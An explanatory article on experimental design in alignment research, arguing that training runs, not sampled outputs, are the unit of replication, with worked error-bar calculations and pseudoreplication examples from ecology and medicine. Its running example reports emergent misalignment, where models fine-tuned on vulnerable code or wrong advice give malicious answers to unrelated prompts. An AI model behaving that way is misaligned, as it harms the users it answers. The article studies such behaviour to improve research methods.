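# Training runs versus sampled outputs as the unit of replication in alignment experiments

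## What a fine-tuning experiment in alignment consists of

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Much of its evidence comes from experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers train a model on data they choose, ask it questions, and count how often its answers are harmful or deceptive. A training run is one complete execution of the training procedure. It produces one set of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to any text. Researchers can generate as many answers as they like from those weights, and each answer to a prompt is called a sample, or output.

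A training run costs far more than a sample, so many studies use only one run or a few, draw hundreds or thousands of samples from each, and calculate error bars from the samples. Whether those error bars apply to the effect of the training depends on the unit of replication, which is what an experimenter has to repeat to find out whether a result would occur again. Statisticians call it pseudoreplication when someone tests a treatment with observations that do not independently repeat it.

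### Fine-tuning, adapters and reinforcement learning

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, the base model, on a much smaller dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset pairs prompts with responses. Training processes these pairs in small batches and, after each batch, adjusts the model's weights to make the responses in that batch more probable.

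Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, which needs less. Each weight matrix W stays frozen, and the model uses W + BA in its place. Training changes only B and A, two thin matrices that together are called an adapter. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at a rank of 32 hold 262,144 between them. In the experiments in *LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells access to fine-tuning, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets.

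Hu and colleagues filled A with random numbers and B with zeros, and starting B at zero is still standard. The product BA is therefore zero at first, so two runs with different random numbers in A start as exactly the same model. They diverge at the first update because the change that training makes to B depends on A.

Fine-tuning can also use reinforcement learning. The dataset then contains prompts without responses. The model writes responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A score carries much less information than a written response. Thinking Machines estimates the difference at roughly a factor of a thousand per token when responses run to thousands of tokens.

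### One experiment from start to finish

Suppose a research group runs an experiment to test whether training on bad medical advice makes a model harmful in general. This hypothetical experiment has the usual parts of a fine-tuning experiment.

The group takes Qwen3.8-27B as its base model and prepares two datasets. Both contain the same 6,000 medical questions, with subtly wrong answers in the harmful dataset and correct answers in the control dataset. Each dataset defines one arm, or condition, of the experiment. The group also chooses the training method (LoRA at rank 32), the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Together with the base model and dataset, these settings make up an arm's recipe. The group then runs each recipe once, producing two fine-tuned models.

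The group then gives each model 50 prompts that have nothing to do with medicine, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. Each model answers each prompt 20 times, for 1,000 outputs per arm. Another language model, the judge, follows written scoring instructions to label each output as misaligned or not. It labels 120 outputs (12%) from the harmful arm and 80 (8%) from the control arm as misaligned, and the group reports that harmful medical training raised the misalignment rate by four percentage points.

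Fine-tuning on harmless data can also degrade a model, so a control rate can be as high as 8% even when the model saw only correct answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned completions 22% of the time after training on secure code. An experiment therefore needs the control arm, because the base model alone would be the wrong comparison.

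The invented design resembles several published ones. Schreiber and Goldstein trained LoRA adapters on 5,400 examples of insecure or secure code, used two seeds per recipe for their open models, and drew three completions for each of 240 prompts. For *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained one model on each of three harmful datasets and drew eight outputs for each of 168 prompts, or 1,344 per model. They write that repeating the work with new prompts and independent runs would establish how far their findings generalise.

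### Emergent misalignment

The experiment imitates research on emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow flawed task. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) credit the discovery to Jan Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with vulnerable code. The model then gave malicious answers to prompts unrelated to programming. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, 7.5% of the insecure-code model's answers to Betley's eight main questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on secure code.

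Wang and colleagues got the same effect from wrong advice in eight other domains, including health, law and car maintenance, and from reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Researchers disagree about how reliable the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein found it on both seeds in only two of twelve open models, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it is considerably more brittle than earlier work implied and may partly reflect dataset artefacts. Much of the published evidence on how training runs differ comes from this research.

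### Where chance enters

If the group repeated the whole experiment, it would not get 12% and 8% again, because chance affects the results at several steps. Drawing more outputs and training again both provide more data, but they repeat different sets of these steps.

| Source of chance | What varies | Do more outputs from the same model redraw it? | Does a new run with a new seed redraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
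| Pretraining | The base model's own starting weights and order of text | No | No; only a newly pretrained base model would |
| Adapter initialisation | The random numbers in A | No | Yes |
| Data order | The sequence of the 6,000 examples | No | Yes |
| Hardware nondeterminism during training | Rounding errors in the weights | No | Yes, and so does a new run with the old seed |
| Choice of prompts | Which 50 prompts the group uses | No | No; only new prompts would |
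| Sampling temperature | Which token comes next in each output | Yes | Yes, since a new model needs new outputs |
| Judge | The label on a given output | Its random slips, yes; its general leanings, no | The same |

A seed is the starting number for a computer's random-number generator. The same seed always produces the same sequence of numbers, so it fixes both the contents of A and the order of the examples. The order matters because each batch changes the weights that the next batch updates.

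Repeating a run with the same seed does not guarantee the same weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms. Graphics processors add many terms in parallel and do not always add them in the same order. The resulting differences are tiny at first, but hundreds of updates can enlarge them. Rounding differences can also arise, on a smaller scale, when the finished model generates text.

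At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the temperature setting determines how it picks one. At temperature 1, sampling draws from those probabilities unchanged, while at temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token. Studies of emergent misalignment commonly sample at temperature 1, so 20 answers to one prompt can differ. Reinforcement learning also brings this randomness into training, because the model learns from its own sampled responses.

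The choice of prompts can change measured alignment substantially and deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Haseeb and Tahir tested the same model, trained on financial advice, on two sets of prompts. It was misaligned in 34.5% of outputs on their 168 prompts and in 50.7% on a separate set of nine. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared runs with different learning-rate schedules and looked for the largest alignment advantage of any run over another with higher training loss. The largest gap was 1.5 points out of 100 on 320 questions, but 14.4 points on a subset of 24 of those questions. Drawing 100 outputs per question did not make up for using so few questions.

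Random error in the judge is a smaller worry. Schreiber and Goldstein had Claude Haiku 4.5 score the same 100 completions three times, and 94% of the scores were identical each time. Changing the judge made a larger difference. On a scale from 0 to 10, Haiku's average score was 4.37 and GPT-4.1-mini's was 3.23. Scoring more outputs does not correct for a judge that is systematically harsh.

When the group goes from 20 outputs per prompt to 200, it averages away the randomness of sampling and the judge's occasional mistakes, but not the effects of whatever happened during training. One of the reinforcement-learning runs by Wang and colleagues shows how large those effects can be. They rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for wrong health advice, and the run collapsed and never earned a high reward, while the runs in the other domains eventually did. Sampling more outputs from the collapsed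 model would have measured the collapse more precisely, but someone would have to run the recipe again to learn whether the recipe or bad luck caused it.

### Error bars for the invented experiment

The standard error of an estimate is its typical distance from the true value, given the randomness of the data. For a rate p measured on n independent outputs, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). The harmful arm has p = 0.12 and n = 1,000, so its standard error is 1.03 percentage points. The control arm's is 0.86 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or 1.34 points.

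A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, which here gives a range of 1.4 to 6.6 points. Over many repetitions of the experiment, about 95% of intervals built this way contain the true value, provided the standard error accounts for everything that would change between repetitions.

The p-value is the probability of observing a difference at least this large if the true difference were zero. The four-point difference is about three standard errors, so the p-value is about 0.003. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

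Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. If the true rates were 12% and 8%, an experiment with 1,000 independent outputs per arm would reach significance about 85% of the time.

Each of these figures depends on the n in the formula, which assumes that the n outputs are independent. But the group's outputs share 50 prompts, and those within each arm also come from a single training run.

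### What a run costs and what an output costs

According to Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*, training Qwen3.8-27B costs $4.103 per million tokens and generating text with it costs $5.595 per million. Training costs less per token, but a run costs far more than an output because it processes the whole dataset. If the 6,000 examples average 400 tokens each, one run takes 2.4 million tokens and costs $9.85. A 300-token output costs about a sixth of a cent, so one run costs as much as about 5,900 outputs, excluding the judge's fees.

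The ratio is higher for GPT-4.1. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists $25 per million training tokens and $12 per million output tokens, so the same run would cost $60, the price of 16,700 outputs. OpenAI has also closed fine-tuning to new users.

At ten dollars a run, the group could afford ten runs per arm for about $200. The cost rises with the size of the model, the size of the dataset and the number of arms. Thinking Machines charges $32 per million training tokens for Kimi-K3.1-Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, so each run of the invented recipe would cost about $77 on that model.

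Suppose the group has ten dollars left. It could buy more outputs, split between its two existing models, which would halve the standard error of the difference from 1.34 points to 0.67. Or it could pay for one more training run of one recipe, which would give the group its first evidence of how much two runs of that recipe differ. The choice depends on whether the group considers its sample size in each arm to be 1,000, the number of outputs, or one, the number of training runs that produced them.

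## The experimental unit and pseudoreplication

Agricultural researchers faced this question long before language models existed. A trial that fertilises one plot and not another cannot isolate the fertiliser's effect, however many plants the researchers weigh, because any two plots also differ in soil and drainage. *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) quotes R. A. Fisher and John Wishart, who wrote in 1930 that nobody would dream of such a comparison any longer. The plot is the experimental unit here, the smallest thing to which the experimenter independently applies a treatment. Weighing more plants measures each plot better, but the trial still has only one plot per treatment.

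The unit of observation is the thing a researcher measures, and the unit of analysis is what counts as one data point in the statistical test. Both are the same as the experimental unit when a doctor gives each patient a drug or a placebo and takes one reading from each. The three are no longer all the same when the treatment is applied once to many things that can each be measured.

| | Trial of a teaching method | Simulation of a computer network | Fine-tuning experiment |
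|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental unit | Class | Simulation run | Training run |
| Unit of observation | Pupil | Data packet | Output |
| Sound unit of analysis | Class average | Mean delay in one run | Misalignment rate of one run |

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a guide for engineering students, gives the example of a student who simulates a million network packets and computes a standard error with n = 1,000,000. If the packets all came from one run, with one seed and one network layout, the student has observed a single experimental unit a million times, and the confidence interval can be too narrow by more than a factor of ten. Krishnamachari advises students to find the level at which the experimental conditions are drawn afresh, summarise each independent run in one number, and compute the statistics from those numbers.

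The researcher chooses the unit of analysis, but the experimental unit depends on the design. *Pseudoreplication capstone* (Hurlbert, 2010) points out that researchers must decide what will receive the treatment before they can order the materials for an experiment. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) asks researchers to define the unit of analysis in advance and lists pseudoreplication among the common failures in that field.

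### Hurlbert's definition

The ecologist Hurlbert coined the word "pseudoreplication" for tests of a treatment effect that use "an error term inappropriate to the hypothesis being considered". The error term is the chance variation that a test compares the observed difference against. For a question about the effect of harmful medical data, the appropriate error term is the variation between runs trained on the same data. The 1.34-point standard error in the invented experiment came instead from the variation among outputs of a single model.

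Hurlbert examined 176 ecological field experiments and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used inferential statistics. Pseudoreplication is an error of analysis. An experiment with one unit per treatment may be the best that is feasible, and Hurlbert objected only when researchers gave its results "an unmerited veneer of rigor" by running a significance test on them. Hurlbert used the term implicit pseudoreplication for the same error made without a test, when researchers treat two non-overlapping confidence intervals as proof of a treatment effect even though the intervals reflect only variation within each unit.

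A valid test does not always require several units per treatment. One line of Hurlbert's 1984 abstract implied that it does, but he later admitted in *On misinterpretations of pseudoreplication and related matters* that the line went too far. If a farmer gives each of eight plots a different dose of fertiliser, the scatter of the yields around a fitted line can serve as the error term. An alignment group could likewise do eight training runs, each with its own seed and proportion of harmful data, and use all eight in the test even though each treatment has only one run.

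### Simple, temporal and sacrificial pseudoreplication

An experiment has simple pseudoreplication when it applies each treatment to only one unit and takes many samples from that unit. Hurlbert illustrates this with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles. A researcher sprays one half of a field and not the other, and the halves happen to hold 52 and 50 beetles per square metre. With three samples from each half, a test at the 5% level wrongly finds an effect 6% of the time. This rises to 16% with 30 samples, 42% with 100 and 88% with 300. If the researcher instead sprays randomly chosen small plots all over the field, the error rate stays at 5% however many plots there are.

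An experiment with one training run per arm has the same structure. Suppose that the harmful and control data have the same effect, but chance variation in training leaves one model with a true misalignment rate of 11% and the other with 9%. A test on 100 independent outputs per model finds a significant difference about 8% of the time. With 1,000 outputs per model, it finds one 32% of the time, and with 10,000, almost always. The two models do differ, but a researcher would be wrong to attribute the difference to the data.

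Temporal pseudoreplication occurs when a researcher samples one unit on successive dates and counts the dates as replicates. For example, an ecologist might sample one treated and one untreated pond monthly for six months and enter six data points per treatment. The fine-tuning counterpart is counting checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training, as replicates. Six checkpoints of one run share an adapter initialisation and a data order, and each one after the first is the previous one with further updates. If something unusual happened early in the run, all the later checkpoints are likely to reflect it. Plotting the checkpoints is a sound way to follow the course of training, provided they are not counted as six runs.

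Sacrificial pseudoreplication is the most wasteful form, because the researcher has replicates but discards the information about how much they vary. In Hurlbert's invented example, an ecologist asks whether foxes change the sex ratio of voles and fences two of four plots. The plots in one arm are 63% and 56% male, and those in the other are 60% and 43%. The ecologist pools the voles in each arm, compares 61% with 44%, and gets a p-value just under 0.05. But the plot with 43% males supplied 227 of the 303 voles, so one odd plot produced the result. A t-test on the four plot percentages, which compares the difference between the arms with the spread within them, gives a p-value of about 0.47.

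An alignment group commits pseudoreplication if it trains two runs per arm, pools their outputs and treats those outputs as independent. Suppose the measured behavior appears in 18% and 6% of outputs from the two harmful runs, and in 9% and 7% from the two control runs, with 1,000 outputs per run. The pooled rates are 12% and 8%, and a test that treats the 2,000 outputs in each arm as independent gives a p-value of about 0.00002. A test on the four run rates gives about 0.58. Pooling also hides the fact that the harmful arm contains both the highest and the lowest rate.

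Some researchers first test whether the replicates within an arm differ, and pool them if the test finds no difference. The vole data would pass because the plots within each arm don't differ significantly. But with so few replicates and modest samples, such a test can easily miss real differences. Hurlbert says the error persists partly because three textbooks in effect recommend this procedure.

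### Medicine and neuroscience

Medical statisticians reached the same conclusion from trials that randomise groups. Some treatments, such as a health campaign or a change in hospital routine, can only be given to a whole village or ward. Jerome Cornfield, an American biostatistician, analysed these trials in a short 1978 paper, *Randomization by Group*. People in one village resemble each other, so a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand people drawn separately. Statisticians now express this loss as a smaller effective sample size. The number of villages also limits how well the researcher can estimate the error term. With one village per arm, the researcher cannot estimate it at all, because no arm has a second village for comparison. Cornfield called it "an exercise in self-deception" to randomise groups and then analyse individuals as if they had been randomised.

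In neuroscience, measurements are often nested within animals. A researcher who gives a drug to five mice and records from 40 neurons in each has 200 measurements but only five experimental units. For a 2010 paper, Stanley Lazic examined one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and found pseudoreplication in 12% of the articles, with reason to suspect it in another 36% that gave too little detail to tell.

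A later survey by Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) covers experiments more like fine-tuning than any of these. They looked at animal experiments in which researchers treated a parent and measured the offspring, and judged that only 22% had replicated the correct experimental unit. The unit is the treated mother, so ten pups from her litter are ten observations of one treatment. Similarly, outputs sampled from one fine-tuned model are repeated observations of one training run, although their number is limited only by the sampling budget.

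### The argument, premise by premise

The case for treating the run as the unit of replication can be set out in three premises:

1. The researcher applies the treatment to the run.
2. All outputs of a run come from the same weights.
3. Runs of the same recipe differ in their true rates of misalignment.

It follows that more outputs from one run do not replicate the treatment. They replicate the measurement of one treated model.

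The first premise holds whenever the treatment is training. The group decides which dataset a run gets, and every output of that run then belongs to the same arm. An experimenter must be able to assign the treatment separately to each experimental unit. A group can randomly choose the dataset for the next run, but it cannot assign a single output of the harmful model to the control arm. Each output does in a sense receive the treatment, since the harmful data shaped the weights behind it, much as each pupil in a class receives a new teaching method, but that does not make it a separate unit. The premise fails for treatments applied through the prompt, because the prompt can differ from one output to the next.

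Outputs sampled from a model with fixed weights are independent in the sense that each answer to a given prompt uses fresh random numbers and has no influence on the next. Koehnle and Schank (2009), in *An Ancient Black Art*, made this point about fish in a pond, arguing that measuring one fish tells you nothing about the size of the others. Hurlbert replied that independence has meaning only in relation to a particular hypothesis. Random samples from two plots, one treated with herbicide, are independent for testing whether the plots differ but not for testing whether herbicide has an effect.

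Both sides can seem right because the covariance between two outputs of the same run depends on whether that run's misalignment rate is taken as known. Let μ be the average misalignment rate over all the runs a recipe could produce, and let run j have the true rate μ + u, where u is that run's chance deviation from the average and has variance τ² across runs. Each output scores 1 if it is misaligned and 0 otherwise. Two outputs of run j have zero covariance if the run's rate is already known, but covariance τ² if the goal is to estimate μ, because both contain the same u.

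Suppose the mean misalignment rate across runs, μ, is 10%, and the runs' rates have a standard deviation of three percentage points. One misaligned output then raises the probability that another output of the same run is misaligned from 10% to 10.9%. Fish from the same pond in Koehnle and Schank's example are dependent in the same way, unless the biologist already knows how well fed the pond is. The dependence between any two outputs is slight, but it adds up because 1,000 outputs from one run contain about half a million pairs.

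The argument depends mostly on the third premise. If τ² were zero, every run of a recipe would have the same rate, and 1,000 outputs from one run would estimate it as precisely as one output from each of 1,000 runs. Whether τ² is large enough to matter is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between recipes. Random adapters, data order and rounding errors are all reasons to expect some variation between runs, and Wang and colleagues' collapsed o3-mini run may be an example of it.

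Ecologists once hoped to avoid the need for replication by making their experimental units nearly identical. They filled aquaria from the same source, checked that the tanks looked alike, and assigned one tank to each treatment. Hurlbert quotes the ecologist Robert Whittaker, who had used replicates and found that tanks under supposedly identical conditions differed far more than expected, and that small early differences usually grew. Two fine-tuning runs start out far more alike than two aquaria, but they can also diverge.

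An experiment with one run per arm cannot check the third premise, because its data contain no information about τ². A group that reports output-level error bars as error bars for the treatment in effect assumes that τ² is negligible. Earlier work on the same recipe might justify that assumption, in which case the group should cite it.

### The critics

Lauri Oksanen, an ecologist who studied the effects of grazing and predators on Arctic vegetation, mounted the best-known attack on the concept. Oksanen (2001), in *Logic of experiments in ecology*, argued that large systems matter most and are the hardest to replicate, and that reviewers were driving ecologists towards small, tidy experiments on questions of less interest. There was also an argument from logic. A theory that applies to all lakes applies to any lake, so one treated lake and one control can test it, and other researchers can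 supply replicates later. Oksanen wanted inferential statistics in every such study, with a formula for how far they reach:

p₀ = pₛ + pₗ − pₛpₗ

Here p₀ is the probability of seeing the observed difference if the treatment does nothing, pₛ is the probability that sampling error produces it, and pₗ is the probability that some local factor does. Researchers can get pₛ from the significance test, but they have to estimate pₗ from their knowledge of the system.

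The formula gives an answer that Hurlbert could accept for the invented experiment. The test on 1,000 outputs per arm gave a p-value of 0.003. If people who know the recipe put pₗ, the chance that training luck alone would produce a four-point gap, at 0.2, then p₀ is 0.202. Ten times as many outputs would lower it only to 0.200. Oksanen was considering cases where experienced ecologists agree that pₗ is close to zero, and for a lake they may have only their judgement to go on. But an alignment group can often estimate pₗ by running the recipe again.

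Hurlbert replied that Oksanen had misread a criticism of faulty analysis as a ban on unreplicated experiments. When a theory is tested on a single pair of units, enough measurements will almost always show a significant difference even if the treatment does nothing, because two units always differ somewhat. That difference is equally likely to go in either direction, so a theory that predicts only that the treated unit will score higher has an even chance of being confirmed when it is false.

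Oksanen answered in *The devil lies in details* that good theories predict not just the direction of a change but changes so large that chance is not a believable explanation, such as the destruction of all woody plants on an island without predators. But Oksanen granted that researchers deserve the label "pseudoreplication" when they present a contrast as a statistically demonstrated treatment effect without the design to support it. He proposed calling large unreplicated manipulations "experimental events". By then the two disagreed less than their tone suggests. A jump from near zero to half of all outputs might qualify as an experimental event, but the difference between 8% and 12% would not, and researchers rely on p-values most for such small differences.

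The second criticism came from comparative psychology. In *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem*, Schank and Koehnle complained that editors and reviewers used the concept of pseudoreplication to accept or reject work, although hardly anyone had examined it critically. They argued that the concept rests on a misunderstanding of statistical independence, and that averaging the measurements within each unit loses statistical power. The claim about power is wrong in the standard case. Hurlbert notes that a full nested analysis, which keeps every measurement and models the units explicitly, gives the same p-value for the treatment as a test on the unit averages. A test on pooled outputs rejects the null hypothesis more often because it uses the wrong error term.

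Of the other commentators the journal invited, only one broadly agreed with Schank and Koehnle. Coss (2009), in *Pseudoreplication conventions are testable hypotheses*, argued that claims about lost independence need empirical confirmation in each case. This is the most useful of the criticisms because it applies to the third premise, which is empirical. But it doesn't justify using one run per arm, because testing whether runs differ requires training more than one.

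### Hard cases

When an experiment varies a trigger or system prompt within one model, prompts are legitimate experimental units because the treatment can be assigned separately to each prompt. Suppose a group suspects that its harmful model misbehaves more when a prompt mentions a hospital. It tests 50 prompts with and without that mention, sampling 20 outputs from each version. The sample size is 50, because each prompt gives one difference in misbehavior rate. The 20 outputs per version only make that difference more precise.

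The result holds for this model. Hurlbert describes the same limit for oak and maple leaves left to rot in mesh bags at a single spot in a lake. Bags scattered at random over that spot allow a valid comparison of the two species there, but a claim about the whole lake needs more spots. Similarly, a claim that harmful medical training makes models sensitive to hospitals needs more training runs, each contributing one estimate of the trigger's effect.

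Fisher himself once confused the two levels. In 1923 he and a colleague analysed a trial with manure on one half of a field and 12 potato varieties in plots across both halves. The design allowed a comparison of the varieties, but Fisher also tested the effect of the manure, even though each condition had only one half-field. In a fine-tuning study, the training data correspond to the manure and the prompts to the potato varieties. With only one training run per dataset, the outputs can support a valid test of a trigger in the prompts but not of the dataset's effect.

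Training both arms from the same seed gives the harmful and control runs the same initial adapter and, if the datasets line up, the same order of questions. This is good practice, which statisticians call blocking, and it can remove some of the noise from the comparison if a good or bad start affects both arms alike. It does not add replicates, because the two runs form one pair. Five seeds, each used once in both arms, give five differences to analyse.

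If all five harmful runs use seed 1 and all five control runs use seed 2, the runs within each arm differ only through rounding. Hurlbert's equivalent is an aquarium experiment in which each treatment's tanks share their own water supply, so a contaminant in one pipe reaches every tank of one treatment and none of the other. Hurlbert considered it acceptable to give every tank its own supply or to connect all the tanks of all treatments to a single one. If both arms shared a single seed, though, researchers would learn only what happens from that starting point.

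Outputs sampled from one training run at steps 200 and 400 are enough to show whether misalignment rose between those steps in that run, just as repeated samples can show that one pond has changed. But a recommendation to stop training at step 200 is a claim about the training recipe. For that claim, each run provides one before-and-after difference, and the sample size is the number of runs.

**Two base models under one dataset.** Suppose the group fine-tunes Qwen3.8-27B and a larger model on the same harmful data, with five runs each, and the larger model behaves worse. Five runs per base model allow a fair test of whether these two models respond differently to this recipe, but not of whether larger models are more susceptible, because the two also differ in pretraining data, architecture and much else. For the claim about size, the experimental unit is the base model, and the group would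 still have only one of each size if it added fifty more fine-tuning runs.

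## What more samples add to statistical power

Sampling more outputs from each training run makes an experiment more precise, but only up to a limit that depends on how much runs of the same recipe differ.

### The variance of an arm's mean

Take an arm with R training runs and n outputs from each run. For now, suppose that every output answers its own prompt, drawn at random from a large pool, so that the prompts need no separate treatment. An output's score, 1 if it is misaligned and 0 if not, is the true rate of its run, μ + u, plus a remainder e:

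y = μ + u + e

As before, μ is the recipe's average rate and u is the run's deviation from that average. The variance of u is the between-run variance τ², and the variance of e is the within-run variance σ².

The average of the n outputs from one run is μ + u plus the average of n separate values of e. The values of e partly cancel, so their average has variance σ²/n. The deviation u doesn't cancel, because all n outputs share it. The run's average therefore has variance τ² + σ²/n, and averaging over R independent runs divides that by R:

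Var(arm mean) = τ²/R + σ²/(Rn)

A larger n shrinks only the second term, while a larger R shrinks both.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a recipe has an average misalignment rate of 20% and that the true rates of its runs have a standard deviation of five percentage points, so about two thirds of runs fall between 15% and 25%. A yes-or-no outcome with probability 0.2 has a total variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The between-run variance is 0.05² = 0.0025, which leaves 0.1575, or more than 98% of the total, within runs. A researcher could easily conclude from this that differences between runs are too small to matter.

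With one run and 1,000 outputs, the standard error of the arm's mean is √(0.0025 + 0.0001575), or 5.2 percentage points. With 100,000 outputs it is √(0.0025 + 0.0000016), or 5.0 points. The extra 99,000 outputs reduce the standard error by only about 0.15 points. If the 1,000 outputs instead come from four runs, with 250 from each, the standard error falls to 2.8 points.

The formula for independent outputs, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives a standard error of 1.3 points for 1,000 outputs and 0.13 points for 100,000. These figures are too small by factors of four and forty, respectively.

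### Effective sample size and its ceiling

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between runs:

ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

It is also the correlation between two outputs of the same run. In the example it is 0.0025/0.16, or exactly 1/64. The survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced the term "design effect" for the factor by which a sampling scheme inflates the variance of an estimate. Dividing the variance of the arm's mean by (τ² + σ²)/(Rn), the variance that Rn independent outputs would have, gives

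design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

With 1,000 outputs per run, the design effect is 1 + 999/64 = 16.6, so the true standard error is √16.6, or 4.1, times the one that assumes independence. A correlation this small has little effect when each run supplies few outputs, but the effect grows with the number of outputs. Nugent and Kleinman (2021), in *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, calculated the same multiplier for medical trials that randomise whole groups (clusters), with an intraclass correlation of 0.01. It was 1.04 with ten people per cluster, 1.41 with 100 and 3.31 with 1,000. Clusters of 1,000 are rare in medical trials because few hospitals can supply that many patients, but any fine-tuned model can generate that many outputs.

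The effective sample size is the actual number of outputs divided by the design effect:

effective sample size = Rn/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As the number of outputs per run (n) grows, the effective sample size approaches R/ρ but never exceeds it, where R is the number of runs and ρ is the correlation between outputs from the same run. In the example recipe, ρ is 1/64, so one run can never provide more information about the recipe than one output from each of 64 separate runs. Drawing 1/ρ outputs from each run, here 64, gives about half the maximum effective sample size.

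Extra samples help much more if runs are nearly alike. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.5 points instead of 5, the between-run variance is 0.000025, ρ is 1/6,400, and the ceiling for one run rises to 6,400 effective outputs. The table compares the two cases for a single run. Its last two columns give the false-positive rate of a test that treats all outputs as independent.

| Outputs from the run | Standard error, runs differ by 5 points | Standard error, runs differ by 0.5 points | Effective outputs, 5 points | Effective outputs, 0.5 points | False positives, 5 points | False positives, 0.5 points |
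|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 | 4.0 | 39 | 98 | 22% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 60 | 865 | 63% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 0.64 | 64 | 3,903 | 88% | 22% |
| 100,000 | 5.0 | 0.52 | 64 | 6,015 | 96% | 63% |

With a spread of 0.5 points between runs, going from 100 to 1,000 outputs cuts the standard error by two thirds, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 halves it. A group that knew its runs were this similar could reasonably train once and sample many outputs. Even so, the output-level test becomes unreliable once the sample is large enough. At 100,000 outputs, its error rate is 63%, the same as for the more variable recipe at 1,000, because the design effect depends almost entirely on the product of n and ρ.

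### False positives with one run per arm

The false-positive rates in the table come from a four-step calculation. Suppose that the harmful and control data have the same effect, so both arms have an average rate of 20%, and that the group trains one run per arm and draws 1,000 outputs from each.

1. The test treats the outputs as independent, so it uses a standard error for the difference of √(2 × 0.16/1,000), or 1.79 points.
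2. At the 5% level it calls any difference larger than 1.96 × 1.79 = 3.51 points significant.
3. The difference between two runs actually has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.0026575), or 7.29 points.
4. The threshold is therefore only 3.51/7.29 = 0.48 standard deviations from zero. If the runs' rates follow a normal distribution, a difference falls outside that range 63% of the time.

With 100,000 outputs per run, the threshold falls to 0.35 points, but the standard deviation of the difference falls only to 7.07 points. The test then gives a significant result 96% of the time, even though the two datasets are equivalent.

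Even when training has a real effect, sampling more outputs can make a wrong conclusion more likely. Suppose that harmful training raises the average rate from 20% to 24%. With one run per arm and 1,000 outputs from each run, 52% of experiments show a significant increase and 15% show a significant decrease. With 100,000 outputs from each run, 27% show a significant decrease, because the extra outputs make inconclusive results significant, many of them in the wrong direction.

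Adding runs doesn't lower the false positive rate if the analysis still pools the outputs. Going from one run per arm to ten divides the true variance of the estimated difference between arms by ten, but it also divides the variance the test assumes by ten, so their ratio stays the same. A pooled test on ten runs per arm, with 1,000 outputs per run, still gives a false positive 63% of the time.

Biologists have run into this problem when measuring gene activity in many single cells from each of a few people and testing whether two groups of people differ. In *A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies*, Zimmerman, Espeland and Langefeld (2021) simulated such data with no difference between the groups. With five people per group, a widely used method that treats cells as independent gave false positives 56% of the time at 50 cells per person and 86% at 500. With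 forty people per group, the rates were 56% and 89%. Adding a term for the person each cell came from reduced the rate at 50 cells per person to 7% with five people per group and 5% with forty.

### Why a single run cannot reveal the between-run variance

A group with one run per arm can't correct its standard error with the design effect, because it has no way to estimate ρ from its own data. The usual estimate of the between-run variance starts from the spread of the runs' observed rates. If r is a run's observed rate and r̄ the average over the R runs of an arm, the sample variance of the rates is

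s² = Σ(r − r̄)²/(R − 1)

On average, the sample variance of the runs' rates, s², equals τ² + σ²/n, where τ² is the variance between runs, σ² is the variance between outputs within a run, and n is the number of outputs per run. Researchers can estimate σ² from the outputs within each run, then subtract σ²/n from s² to estimate τ². With only one run (R = 1), s² is undefined however many outputs they draw, because the sum of squared deviations and its divisor, R − 1, are both zero.

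Comparing the two arms has the same problem. The observed gap is the effect of the data, plus the harmful run's deviation, minus the control run's deviation, plus sampling noise. Enough outputs make the noise negligible, but the gap is still a single number that combines the other three unknowns.

Medical statisticians say that a design with only one cluster per condition has zero degrees of freedom, meaning it has no independent comparisons between units that received the same treatment. In *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design*, Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues (2023) applied this to a Thai trial of a therapy for depression in older adults. One hospital gave the therapy and another gave usual care, with 41 patients in each. Jamshidi-Naeini and colleagues argued that the study should not be called a randomised trial and that its results were associations, not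 evidence of a causal effect.

A second run makes an estimate possible, but a very poor one. Lazic's 2010 paper, *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, gives an example that tests whether two rats, measured ten times each, come from a population with a mean of 50. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from 32.9 to 40.2 (p = 0.0000003), while treating the rats as the units gives an interval from −46.3 to 119.4 (p = 0.29).

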